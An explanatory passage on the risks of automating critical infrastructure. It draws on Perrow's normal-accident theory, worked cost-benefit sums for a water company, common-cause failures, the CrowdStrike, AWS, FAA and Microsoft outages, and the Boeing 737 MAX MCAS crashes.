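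Much of the later argument was about a different result, that fire sizes in the model follow a power law. This means that huge fires are rare, but much less rare than a bell curve would suggest. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that, in a more general version of the model, Carlson and Doyle got this power law only by assuming three other power laws. An owner doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the two weaknesses follow from the firebreaks and the block sizes, whatever the distribution of fire sizes.

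### Perrow and the high-reliability researchers

The owner in Carlson and Doyle's example could get protection by giving up some yield. The Yale sociologist Charles Perrow thought that for some systems no such protection would be enough. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve there stuck open while a control room light suggested it had closed. The operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

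Perrow starts from the fact that small faults happen everywhere. In a system with complex interactions, faults can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators can't make out at the time. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because he argued that they will eventually happen, however well people run the system.

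Perrow did not think better management could solve this, because the two properties need opposite kinds of organisation. When faults combine in puzzling ways, people on the spot need freedom to improvise, but when faults spread fast, they need strict drills and central orders. Extra safety devices may not help either, because each adds another part that can interact with the rest, and managers who feel protected may run the plant harder. He therefore sorted technologies by how bad their accidents could be and how costly it would be to do without them. He wanted societies to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict shipping and some genetic research, and keep improving others, such as air travel and chemical plants.

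In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, looked for organisations that ran dangerous, complicated systems with very few serious accidents. They studied American air traffic control and the Navy's aircraft carriers. On a carrier, jets land within a minute or so of each other on a moving deck, and many of the crew are barely out of school. Officers give orders by rank in quiet periods, but when the ship is busy, whoever knows most about a problem makes the decisions, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews drill constantly, and their officers reward people for reporting their own mistakes.

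This answers Perrow's point about organisation directly, because the same crew switches between central orders and local judgement. It is weaker as proof that such systems can be safe in general, because the researchers chose organisations that had already succeeded, and few owners have a navy's training budget. A carrier also has some slack, since a pilot who can't land can often circle and try again. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the optimistic view on the American handling of nuclear weapons, where everyone had the strongest reasons to be careful. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes a series of close calls, some of which involved the safety devices themselves. Both sides could cite this record, since no weapon had gone off by accident despite the close calls.

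Both camps can explain almost any safety record. If a plant runs for thirty years without disaster, Perrow's followers can say that its accident hasn't happened yet. If it then has one, the other camp can say that the organisation was never highly reliable. Thirty years without disaster is also weak evidence of safety, because a plant with a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year has a 74 per cent chance of lasting that long without one.

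A fair test would start before anyone knew the results. Engineers would rate many systems for complexity and coupling, and a separate team would rate how well each organisation trains its staff and reports errors. Researchers would then count accidents and near misses for decades. If Perrow is right, the complex and tightly coupled systems will have more large accidents even when their managers are excellent. If the Berkeley researchers are right, most of the difference in accident rates will depend on the quality of the organisation. Accident reports are a poor substitute for this test, because an investigator who knows the outcome can nearly always find a warning that someone ignored.

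The airline record supports the high-reliability side, since accidents became rarer while aircraft became more complex. But airlines make more than 35 million flights a year, and the rest of the industry can learn from each crash. A water company has only one network, so it can't rely on large failures to teach it how to prevent them.

### The water company's sums

The company's board can put the disagreement into numbers. Suppose automation saves £10 million a year in running costs and cuts routine faults from 20 a year to 2. Each fault costs £0.2 million, so having fewer faults saves another £3.6 million. The total gain is £13.6 million a year.

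Suppose also that automation brings a 1 per cent chance each year of a failure that stops the whole network for days and costs £2 billion. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the cost, or £20 million a year. This exceeds the gain by £6.4 million, so the company should not automate.

However, the company could spend £2 million a year on a fallback, keeping enough technicians in practice to run the pumps by hand. This would cut the cost of the failure to £400 million and the expected loss to £4 million a year, though it would not prevent the failure. The net gain would then be 13.6 − 2 − 4, or £7.6 million a year. The board should then accept automation, provided that it pays for the fallback every year and the technicians can actually do the work.

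The 1 per cent must be the *extra* chance of disaster that automation brings, because comparing a machine with a perfect operator is misleading. If operators working without automation already had a 0.4 per cent chance of causing the same disaster, automation would add only 0.6 percentage points, and even the version without a fallback would produce a net gain of £1.6 million.

An average can also hide how severe a large failure would be. A 1 per cent chance of such a failure each year means a 26 per cent chance of at least one over thirty years. A government might survive a £2 billion loss and still gain overall in the long run, but a company that goes bankrupt can't benefit from later savings. Nor can earlier savings reverse deaths caused by a lack of water.

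### When the owner bears only part of the loss

The figures so far include everyone's losses. Suppose the company itself would bear only 5 per cent of a large failure, through repairs and lost sales, while households, hospitals and businesses bore the rest. Without a fallback, the company's expected loss would be £1 million a year and its net gain £12.6 million. With the fallback, its expected loss would fall to £0.2 million, but the fallback costs £2 million, so its net gain would be only £11.4 million.

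The company would therefore automate without the fallback. It would be £1.2 million a year better off than with one, but everyone together would be £14 million worse off. A careful board that calculated correctly could still make this choice. At these figures, the company would willingly pay for the fallback only if it bore more than 12.5 per cent of the loss.

Making the company liable for all the damage may not persuade it to pay for the fallback. Suppose the company is worth £500 million and goes bankrupt if it owes more. Without the fallback, the most it can lose is £500 million, an expected loss of £5 million a year. With the fallback, it would have to pay the full £400 million, an expected loss of £4 million a year. The fallback would save the owners £1 million a year but cost them £2 million. A regulator could instead require the fallback as a condition of automating, and check that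 it works. Compulsory insurance could also help, but only if the insurer can pay out £2 billion and charges less to companies that have a working fallback.

### Deciding without a good probability

Everything above depends on the 1 per cent figure, which nobody can measure well. The table shows the yearly gain, in millions of pounds, for other values.

| Yearly chance of large failure | Everyone, no fallback | Everyone, with fallback | Owner, no fallback | Owner, with fallback |
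|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11.6 | 11.2 | 13.5 | 11.6 |
| 0.5% | 3.6 | 9.6 | 13.1 | 11.5 |
| 1% | −6.4 | 7.6 | 12.6 | 11.4 |
| 2% | −26.4 | 3.6 | 11.6 | 11.2 |
| 5% | −86.4 | −8.4 | 8.6 | 10.6 |

Without a fallback, automation is worthwhile for everyone only if the yearly chance of a large failure is below 0.68 per cent. A trial can't show that, because the company would need about 440 years without a large failure to be 95 per cent confident of it from experience alone. Ten years without one would be 90 per cent likely if the true chance were 1 per cent and 99 per cent likely if it were 0.1 per cent, so such a record would hardly help the board to tell the two apart. Pooling the records of 44 similar companies over ten years would give 440 years, but if they all ran the same software, one error could stop them all. Each major update also makes the older records less relevant.

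The board can still decide sensibly without the exact figure. With the fallback, automation pays at any chance up to 2.9 per cent. If the true chance is only 0.1 per cent, the fallback wastes £0.4 million a year, and if it is 1 per cent, the fallback saves £14 million. A board that can't tell which is true should buy the fallback. This is the same choice as accepting less than the highest yield in Carlson and Doyle's forest.

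It also makes sense to test the estimated size of the loss, which the company can do without waiting for a disaster. It can switch off the software in one district on a quiet night and time the technicians. If they take twice as long as planned, the £400 million estimate is too low.

The company can limit the damage by letting the software run only the 80 stations that ten technicians can restart during a heatwave, while operators keep the other 40 on separate controls. If the software failed, nobody would have to run out of water, provided the tanks were full and the technicians set off at once. The company would give up perhaps a third of its £13.6 million gain. Perrow might still object that the two parts could interact in some way nobody has thought of, and the board could not prove him wrong, but a failure would at least have to cross between the separate controls to affect the whole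 network.

Owners will also be given probabilities that are much less reliable than they look. An engineer might estimate that the control software fails completely once in ten years and that the standby system fails to start one time in ten, then multiply the two to get a 1 per cent chance each year that both fail. This is right only if the failures are unrelated. Suppose instead that both systems depend on the same power supply, and that half of the faults that stop the first also stop the second, which is known as common-cause failure. The yearly chance that both fail is then 5 per cent, and automation loses £8.4 million a year even with the technicians standing by.

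## Finding the dependencies that many services share

The shared power supply in that example is easy to find, because someone can follow the cables from both machines to the same switchboard. Other shared causes have no physical connection to trace. Two controllers from different manufacturers count as independent on paper, but they may contain the same piece of software, or one contractor may have set up both with the same mistake.

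### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose each of the water company's stations has two controllers, either of which can stop a pump when pressure surges, and each controller fails once in 1,000 surges. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 1,000 × 1,000 surges, or once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each controller's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a programming error in software they have in common. Reliability engineers call this fraction beta (β). If *p* is the chance that one controller fails, then:

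chance that both fail = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The shared part is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. The other part, coincidence, adds less than one in a million. Both controllers therefore fail together about once in 10,000 surges, a hundred times the first estimate. If each of the 120 stations has 100 surges a year, the company should expect a double failure about once a year instead of once in 83 years.

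A third identical controller would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too. Cutting β from a tenth to a hundredth would help far more, because both controllers would then fail together only about once in 91,000 surges.

An owner can't learn much about β from its own records. Even if one failure in ten has a shared cause, engineers who examine 20 failures will find no shared causes 12 per cent of the time. They have to look for shared causes directly, and the large failures of recent years are a fair guide to where to look.

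### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine instead of one program. Customers could choose to stay a version or two behind on the program. But CrowdStrike also sent small files describing new kinds of attack, and those went to all customers at once.

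The fault was a miscount, according to the analysis that CrowdStrike published that August. One type of file had 21 fields for Falcon to check, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values to check them against. Nobody noticed for months because every earlier file accepted anything in the last field. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file that required a 21st value. Falcon read past the end of its list of values and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the file because it was written to expect 21 values.

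CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't help most of the machines that had already crashed. Falcon loads early in Windows startup, so each machine loaded the bad file and crashed again, usually before it could connect to the network and download the correction. Someone had to start each machine in a recovery mode, delete the file and restart. If the disk was encrypted, they first needed a 48-digit key, and some companies kept their keys on servers that had also crashed.

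Microsoft estimated that the file crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows. The disruption was greater than that percentage suggests, because the customers who buy this kind of protection include airlines, banks and hospitals.

Airlines recovered at very different speeds. American Airlines was running close to normally by the weekend, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Delta's chief executive said that staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. The airline's worst problem was the program that matches crews to flights. The program came back with such a large backlog of changes that it couldn't catch up, so Delta couldn't reliably assign crews to flights even though it had the aircraft and pilots.

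Microsoft suggested that Delta had not modernised its systems as its rivals had. Delta replied that it had spent billions on them, and it later sued CrowdStrike. Microsoft and Delta both had money at stake. Whoever was right, the same file on the same morning disrupted one airline for a day or two and another for five. An airline can't do much about a supplier's miscount, but it can find out in advance how long its crew program needs to process a day of missed changes.

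### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. Programs find its database service, DynamoDB, by looking up a name in the internet's address directory, DNS, which returns a list of numerical addresses. In AWS's Northern Virginia region, the list changes constantly as machines join and leave, so AWS automated the updates. A program called the Planner writes plans for which addresses to use, and programs called Enactors apply them. AWS ran three Enactors in separate places so that updates would continue if one failed.

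AWS's published account describes what went wrong late on 19 October, Pacific time:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, which was true, and then ran into long delays.
2. A faster Enactor put a much newer plan into force and began deleting plans that were far out of date.
3. The delayed Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was no longer valid.
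4. The faster Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now the one in use, and left DynamoDB's address record empty.

Programs that looked up DynamoDB's name got no address, although the machines that ran it had not failed. The automation couldn't repair the record because the deletion had left it in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan. Engineers restored the addresses by hand about two hours and forty minutes after the trouble started.

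By then the fault had spread to the system that starts new virtual servers. This system uses DynamoDB to keep track of the physical machines it can use, and it had lost track of many of them. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to re-register so many machines at once that the attempts timed out and joined the queue again. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers slowed the incoming work, restarted parts of the system and got it fully working about 14 hours after the first fault. AWS also switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct them.

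The accident happened because Enactors overwrote and deleted each other's work, so it could not have happened with only one. AWS ran three to protect against losing one, but this redundancy created a new way to lose the record that all three maintained.

### The American ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, human controllers were directing every flight when the network that carried their radar pictures and radio calls became unreliable. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped departures as a result.

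The contractor L3Harris, which operates the network, was replacing copper lines with optical fibre. As part of the job, its technicians installed routers from Juniper, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) owns, to connect older equipment to newer parts of the network. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave a House subcommittee a preliminary account on 1 December, which FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes at length. On 21 October, a technician tried and failed to install one of these routers in El Dorado, Arkansas. When he returned on 13 November, the main fibre line had a fault that he didn't know about, and the router couldn't configure itself properly. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through" and that a flood of signals then spread across the network from a backup copper line.

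Older equipment received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable, according to FAA figures that MeriTalk reported. The instability affected 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic and several facilities that handle aircraft near airports. Controllers had backup lines, but the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that signals were intermittent on both the primary and backup lines.

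L3Harris stabilized the network by blocking El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where it had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. Departures resumed at 8.15 pm Eastern time, after nearly five hours. Some radar feeds and radio frequencies kept working throughout, and controllers and pilots used them to safely land the nearly 3,500 aircraft in the air, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop.

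The companies disagree about the cause. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, worsened by the change from copper to fibre, and said it had asked the manufacturer for a software change. HPE said its device had worked as the installer configured it and that nobody had asked it for new software. The request apparently went to Cisco, which made the older routers, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. In an analysis that the newspaper saw, Cisco concluded that L3Harris had used Juniper routers with a broadcasting feature switched on at the edge of the network, when they were better suited to the centre. Cisco also said L3Harris prolonged the trouble by taking too long to detect it.

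Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy agreed with the router makers. On 2 December he told senators that the router was sound and that L3Harris had set it up so that messages circulated repeatedly, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. Bedford had placed more emphasis on the faulty fibre line, although he also said the episode exposed a design flaw in the network.

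All of them have something to protect. L3Harris could lose a contract worth close to $1 billion a year, the router makers have products to sell, and the FAA wants $50 billion from Congress to modernise. But their accounts may not conflict. Technicians had installed the same Juniper devices at least 68 times before without trouble, which is evidence against a simple incompatibility. Amarillo had problems as well, so one technician's persistence can't easily explain everything. Perhaps a setting that was harmless at most sites became dangerous when combined with a faulty line and older routers.

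That is still a guess. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and the FAA's oversight of it. He accuses the company of withholding its logs, but L3Harris says FAA officials began reading them the day after the failure. The FAA had not been able to interview the technician by 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*.

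Duffy has already admitted one mistake. KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* reports that when a senator asked why anyone was doing this work on a busy Friday afternoon, he said his department had thought of El Dorado as a remote site with "limited to no impact" on national airspace. That was a reasonable view of what would happen if the site stopped transmitting, but it badly underestimated the effect of the site sending too much.

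### Whether AI caused that month's outages

The ground stop came during a week of other outages. Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November, JPMorgan Chase's banking services on the 16th, and some Apple services and an internal National Security Agency (NSA) network on the 17th. Many people suspected AI. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that someone in the technology industry had blamed AI programs that rewrite code faster than older systems can handle, according to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026). Mullin did not name the person and also called the outages unrelated.

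The organisations gave ordinary causes. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that Bedford said on 14 November there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" in the ground stop, and that Microsoft ruled out AI agents in its own outage. Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) reports that JPMorgan blamed a software bug, Apple an unspecified update, and the NSA scheduled maintenance. These are all self-reports, and Apple's explanation could cover almost anything. Microsoft's and the FAA's explanations are detailed enough for others to challenge, and neither involves AI.

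T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, told the newspaper that so many failures in such a short time were unlikely to be coincidence and pointed to something shared. Nobody can call the cluster improbable without knowing how many such failures happen in an ordinary week. If they happen at random and average two a week, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one week in the year will have six or more. If they average one a week, the chance is only 3 per cent.

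Senator Mark Warner suggested a less direct link. He said AI now finds security holes so quickly that companies must patch many old systems at once, and the systems can't handle the strain. This could well cause outages, but it fits the two best-documented failures poorly. L3Harris was replacing a copper line due to be discontinued. Microsoft's fault came from a change it had rolled out over several weeks in the summer, which does not suggest a rushed patch.

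### Mapping what a service depends on

An owner can look for shared causes of failure before they do any damage. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby sets out a procedure for banks and other financial firms that use AI, and it works for most other dependencies too. The owner starts with a service rather than a list of equipment, and writes down everything the service needs. The owner then asks each supplier what its product depends on, and asks that supplier's suppliers the same question. The aim is to find any supplier that appears in two supply chains everyone had counted as separate.

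The water company might find, for example, that its main and standby programs both need the same login service, so nobody can get into either program when that service fails. It may rent lines from two telephone companies whose cables run through the same duct under a road. Its technicians need telephones to receive the call and fuel to reach the stations, and petrol pumps run on electricity.

The map will have gaps. Suppliers may refuse to answer for commercial or security reasons, and they change their own suppliers without telling anyone. Shelby points out that AI is particularly easy to miss because it often arrives inside a product that a firm bought for another purpose. Switching something off on a quiet night and seeing what else stops is cruder than a questionnaire, but it can reveal links that no supplier mentioned.

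Next, the owner classifies each dependency by how critical it is and how easily the service could do without it. Shelby uses three classes for how easily the service could do without a dependency. A dependency is substitutable if the owner could adopt an alternative with acceptable effort and time. It is degradable if the service could fall back on a reduced or manual method and stay within its impact tolerance. It is irreducible if neither is possible. The impact tolerance is the longest or worst disruption that the owner or regulator has agreed in advance to accept. A manual method counts only if staff can still carry it out.

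| Tier | How critical | How replaceable | What Shelby recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, plan an exit, and work to make it replaceable |
| 2 | High | Substitutable or degradable | Rehearse the alternative regularly |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain it, and watch that critical services don't come to need it |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Ordinary monitoring |

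The FAA's network is a clear case of tier 1. Duffy said he was "stuck with L3Harris" until the government could build a new system, according to CBS News' *Before air travel meltdown, federal transportation officials received years of questions*. He also told senators that changing contractors could add risk. Dependencies often reach this tier through repeated renewals. The FAA awarded the original contract in 2002, and auditors later found that it had improperly authorised ten extensions.

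Shelby's paper is a preprint with invented examples, so there is no evidence yet that firms using the matrix have fewer or shorter outages. El Dorado also shows a gap in the paper. An owner who rates a part by what the service would lose without it will put a remote radio site in a low tier. The owner also needs a second rating for the worst thing each part could do to neighbouring parts while still connected.

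### Five banks and one AI provider

Suppose five banks each have a fifth of a country's customers, and all of them use AI models from the same provider.

| Bank | What the model does | What happens without it | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answers customers' questions | A staffed call centre takes over | 2 |
| B | Screens payments for fraud | Nothing; the bank scrapped its old rule-based program | 1 |
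| C | Screens payments for fraud | The old rule-based program takes over | 2 |
| D | Summarises internal reports | Staff use another model | 4 |
| E | Nothing, according to its own records | See below | Unlisted |

Bank E buys fraud screening from a specialist firm. If the bank asks the firm about its suppliers, it learns that the firm sends every payment to the same provider's model. Bank E has no other way to screen payments, so this is a tier 1 dependency that was missing from the bank's records.

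If the provider goes down for a day, banks B and E must either stop payments or let them through unscreened. Either choice affects 40 per cent of the country's customers. A regulator with all five maps could work out this figure, but neither bank could, because neither can see the other's map.

The model could also keep running but make errors, as the scoring software of Shelby's lender did. Suppose the provider updates it and the new version misses one type of fraud. Bank C still has its old program, but has no warning that it should switch to it. Criminals who find the gap at one bank can use it at all three, which together have 60 per cent of customers.

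The banks may also depend on the same alternatives. Suppose banks B, C and E all sign contracts with a second provider that has enough spare capacity for one of them. Each bank rehearses the switch alone and succeeds. When the first provider fails, all three switch in the same hour, but the second provider can serve only one. Such banks need to rehearse together.

Concentration among suppliers is hard to measure, but there is evidence of it. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the top three model providers made up 44 per cent of all the model providers that firms named, and the top three cloud providers made up 73 per cent of the cloud providers named. British law now lets the Treasury designate suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system, so that regulators can supervise them directly. Shelby notes that commentators expect the designated suppliers to include large AI and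 cloud companies.

Two AI providers may also depend on the same infrastructure. In September 2026, users reported trouble with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini in the same minute, according to Insider.gr's *Έπεσαν ChatGTP, Grok, Claude και Gemini*. The outlet suggested shared cloud services or internet routes as a possible cause. The evidence is weak because it comes from a website that counts complaints, and people who lose their connection may blame whichever service they were using. Still, before paying for a second provider, a bank should ask both providers where their models run.

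### What the remedies cost

A second supplier is the obvious remedy, and two outages in the autumn of 2025 offer some support for it. Nine days after the AWS failure, a mistaken configuration change disrupted Microsoft's Azure cloud across several regions, according to The Tech Portal's *Microsoft Azure and 365 back after global outage, thousands report access issues* (2025). A company that could run on either cloud might have kept going through both outages, but it would have had to pay for both, keep its data up to date on both, and do without any feature that only one offers.

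The switch between the two must also work, and it is rarely used. In 2025, controllers handling traffic for Newark airport lost a line and could not communicate with aircraft for 90 seconds. CBN's *New Details About Newark Airport Snafus* quotes an FAA official's testimony that the second line "did not kick in like it was designed to do". The FAA responded by adding a third line. That helps if the first two fail separately, but much less if the fault is in the switching or in something all three share.

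Using different software should protect against a programming error in one version, but less completely than people hope. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each through a million tests. The programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would have by chance, because different programmers found the same parts of the problem hard.

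Microsoft had an outage in November 2026 even though it runs two independent gateway systems, built differently so that services can move from one to the other if there is a problem. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams moved onto the gateway that also served email, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The move was a routine precaution, but nearly 14 per cent of that gateway's capacity was already out of service. At peak hours the extra load triggered a hidden defect that made servers stop responding, and Microsoft's systems sent their traffic to the remaining servers.

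Failures spread because the remaining servers have to take on the work of those that fail. If ten servers are running at 85 per cent of capacity and one fails, the other nine will run at 94 per cent. If a second fails, the remaining eight would need 106 per cent, so they begin to fail too, and each failure makes the next more likely. During Microsoft's global outage, more than 80 per cent of its servers were unresponsive within two hours. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage* describes how servers that came back met a queue of traffic and went down again.

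The water company can estimate the effect of such added complexity. With identical software, its two controllers fail together about once in 10,000 surges. Suppose that using different software cuts β from a tenth to a fiftieth, but the two controllers then need a new switching device to work together, and a fault in that device disables both. If the device fails once in 20,000 surges, the company loses both controllers about once in 14,000, a modest improvement. If it fails once in 5,000, the company loses both about once in 4,500, which is more often than with identical software. Perrow saw this risk in extra safety devices.

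Staged updates are usually cheaper. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1 per cent of machines first, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million, and the crashes would have been obvious within minutes. CrowdStrike has since started releasing such files in stages. The drawback is that the machines updated last wait longer for protection against new attacks.

Releasing a change in stages works well for faults that show at once. Microsoft released its defective change this way over several weeks, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble because the load was never high enough in that time to expose the fault. The company's tests also missed it because they used less powerful machines. By November, the change was so old that the usual tools for reversing an update were little use. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply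 the correction, restart it again and put it back, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). The check that should block a bad release can also fail, as it did in the Azure failure. The Federal's *Microsoft Azure cloud services restored after major outage; here’s what happened* reports that a software defect let the bad change through.

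Dividing a system into compartments helps contain faults, even ones nobody foresaw. Microsoft now plans to make its failure zones smaller and partition its gateway capacity, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). It already had barriers between groups of servers, but a separate fault stopped them from working, so the new barriers will need testing. Compartments also waste capacity, because a busy one can't use a quiet one's spare capacity.

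The water company could combine compartments with staged updates by running each new version of its software on ten stations through a summer heatwave before installing it on the other 110. An error that appears only under heavy demand would then disable ten stations, which the technicians can restart in an hour. But most of the network would keep the old version, and any security holes the new one was meant to close, for up to a year.

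## Deciding what a machine may do without human approval

A bad update installed on ten stations can disable only those ten, but the software there may still stop pumps and open valves before anyone has checked the decision. The board has to decide which of these actions should require a person's approval first.

### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale for this decision comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT about underwater vehicles that people operate from a distance. Engineers now mostly use the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000):

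| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; a person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists the possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if a person approves |
| 6 | Gives a person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells a person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells a person who asks |
| 9 | Acts, and tells a person only if its own rules call for it |
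| 10 | Decides and acts without involving anyone |

The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters most when the operator is busy or has left the room. If nobody replies, the machine does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. An owner choosing between them should ask which outcome would be safer.

In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman and his colleagues also split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The level of automation can differ at each stage, so a program might collect and analyse every tank reading by itself but leave the choice of action to an operator. They saw little harm in automating the first two stages heavily if the equipment was reliable. They were warier of automating the choice of action where a mistake would have serious consequences, except in emergencies that leave a person no time to respond.

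In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) describe four broad modes of automated control for infrastructure. A machine acts alone on jobs such as balancing electrical loads within milliseconds. It acts under supervision in steady operation and waits for approval before restoring service after a failure. In a crisis, people set the goals and limits, and the machine works only within them. Sharma and Pursiainen argue from standards and earlier research, and nobody has yet tested their modes against the alternatives.

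### Choosing a level for each action

Four things should decide the level:

- how fast the machine must act
- whether someone can undo the act
- whether the machine or a person can check the inputs
- how bad the worst possible act would be

The last of these is about what the equipment could physically do on a wrong command, whatever its designer intended. The water company might answer like this:

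| Action | Time to act | Can it be undone? | Can the inputs be checked? | Worst act | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a pump during a pressure surge | 1–2 seconds | Yes, by restarting it | Yes, with a second pressure sensor | A district relies on its tank for an hour | 7 |
| Set tonight's pumping schedule | Hours | Yes, until the tanks run low | Yes, tank levels are easy to verify | Empty tanks by morning | 6 |
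| Adjust the chlorine dose | Minutes | No, once people drink the water | Partly; laboratory results come later | Thousands of people fall ill | 7 within a narrow band, 5 outside it |
| Shut a large main after a suspected burst | Minutes | Mostly | Poorly; a faulty flow meter can look like a burst | A hospital loses its water | 5 |

Having an operator check a second meter before software shuts a burst main is usually worth the delay, even if a real burst runs for ten minutes longer. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to compare an AI system's false alarms with how often the real event happens. If the company has one large main at each of its 120 stations and one of them bursts every ten days, a model that catches 95 per cent of bursts and gives a false alarm at each station on 1 per cent of ordinary days will produce about 12 false alarms for each real burst. Software that shut the main at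 every alarm would wrongly cut customers off about 12 times for each real burst.

### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward. When the nose was high, the engine housings produced extra lift that tended to push it higher. To make the aircraft handle like older 737s, Boeing added a program called MCAS, which lowered the nose by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

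MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor for this on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. When that sensor gave a high reading while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, this happened:

1. MCAS tilted the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds, and the nose dropped.
2. A pilot could interrupt it by pressing the electric trim switches on the control column, which also tilted the stabiliser back.
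3. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS checked the reading again.
4. If the reading was still high, MCAS started again.

If the sensor works, its reading falls as the nose comes down, and the loop ends. A broken sensor can keep reading high however far the nose drops. A pilot who pressed the switches only briefly would let the system move the stabiliser again without undoing its last movement, and two full movements could take the stabiliser close to its limit.

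Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew raised the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser.

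Boeing then told airlines to use that switch. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used it after MCAS had pushed the nose down twice. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the stabiliser's hand wheel against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, apparently to get the electric trim back, and MCAS lowered the nose again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

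On paper, pilots supervised MCAS, since they could always override it. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. But a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board had reported in 2019 that Boeing did not test how pilots would react to the full set of alarms that a failed sensor triggers. Most airline pilots had never heard of MCAS before the first crash, because Boeing had left it out of their manual.

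The American regulator let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and its movement of the stabiliser is now limited so that a pilot can still hold the nose up with the column alone. Pilots must also train for the failure in a simulator.

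The first change checks the input, and the next two limit what the system can do even if that check fails. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one. That is enough for MCAS because the aircraft can fly without it. A function that has to keep running needs a third sensor so that two can outvote one, but the majority can also be wrong. On a Lufthansa Airbus near Bilbao in 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors froze in nearly the same position. The computers used the readings from the pair that agreed and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control.

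### Silent degradation

Comparing sensors won't help when every sensor works but the model that uses their readings is out of date. Shelby calls this silent degradation. One example is the lender whose loan scores kept arriving on time but became less accurate. It can also happen when a supplier replaces the model behind a service. If the owner has set an impact tolerance of four hours' downtime, a service that is often wrong but never goes down won't breach it.

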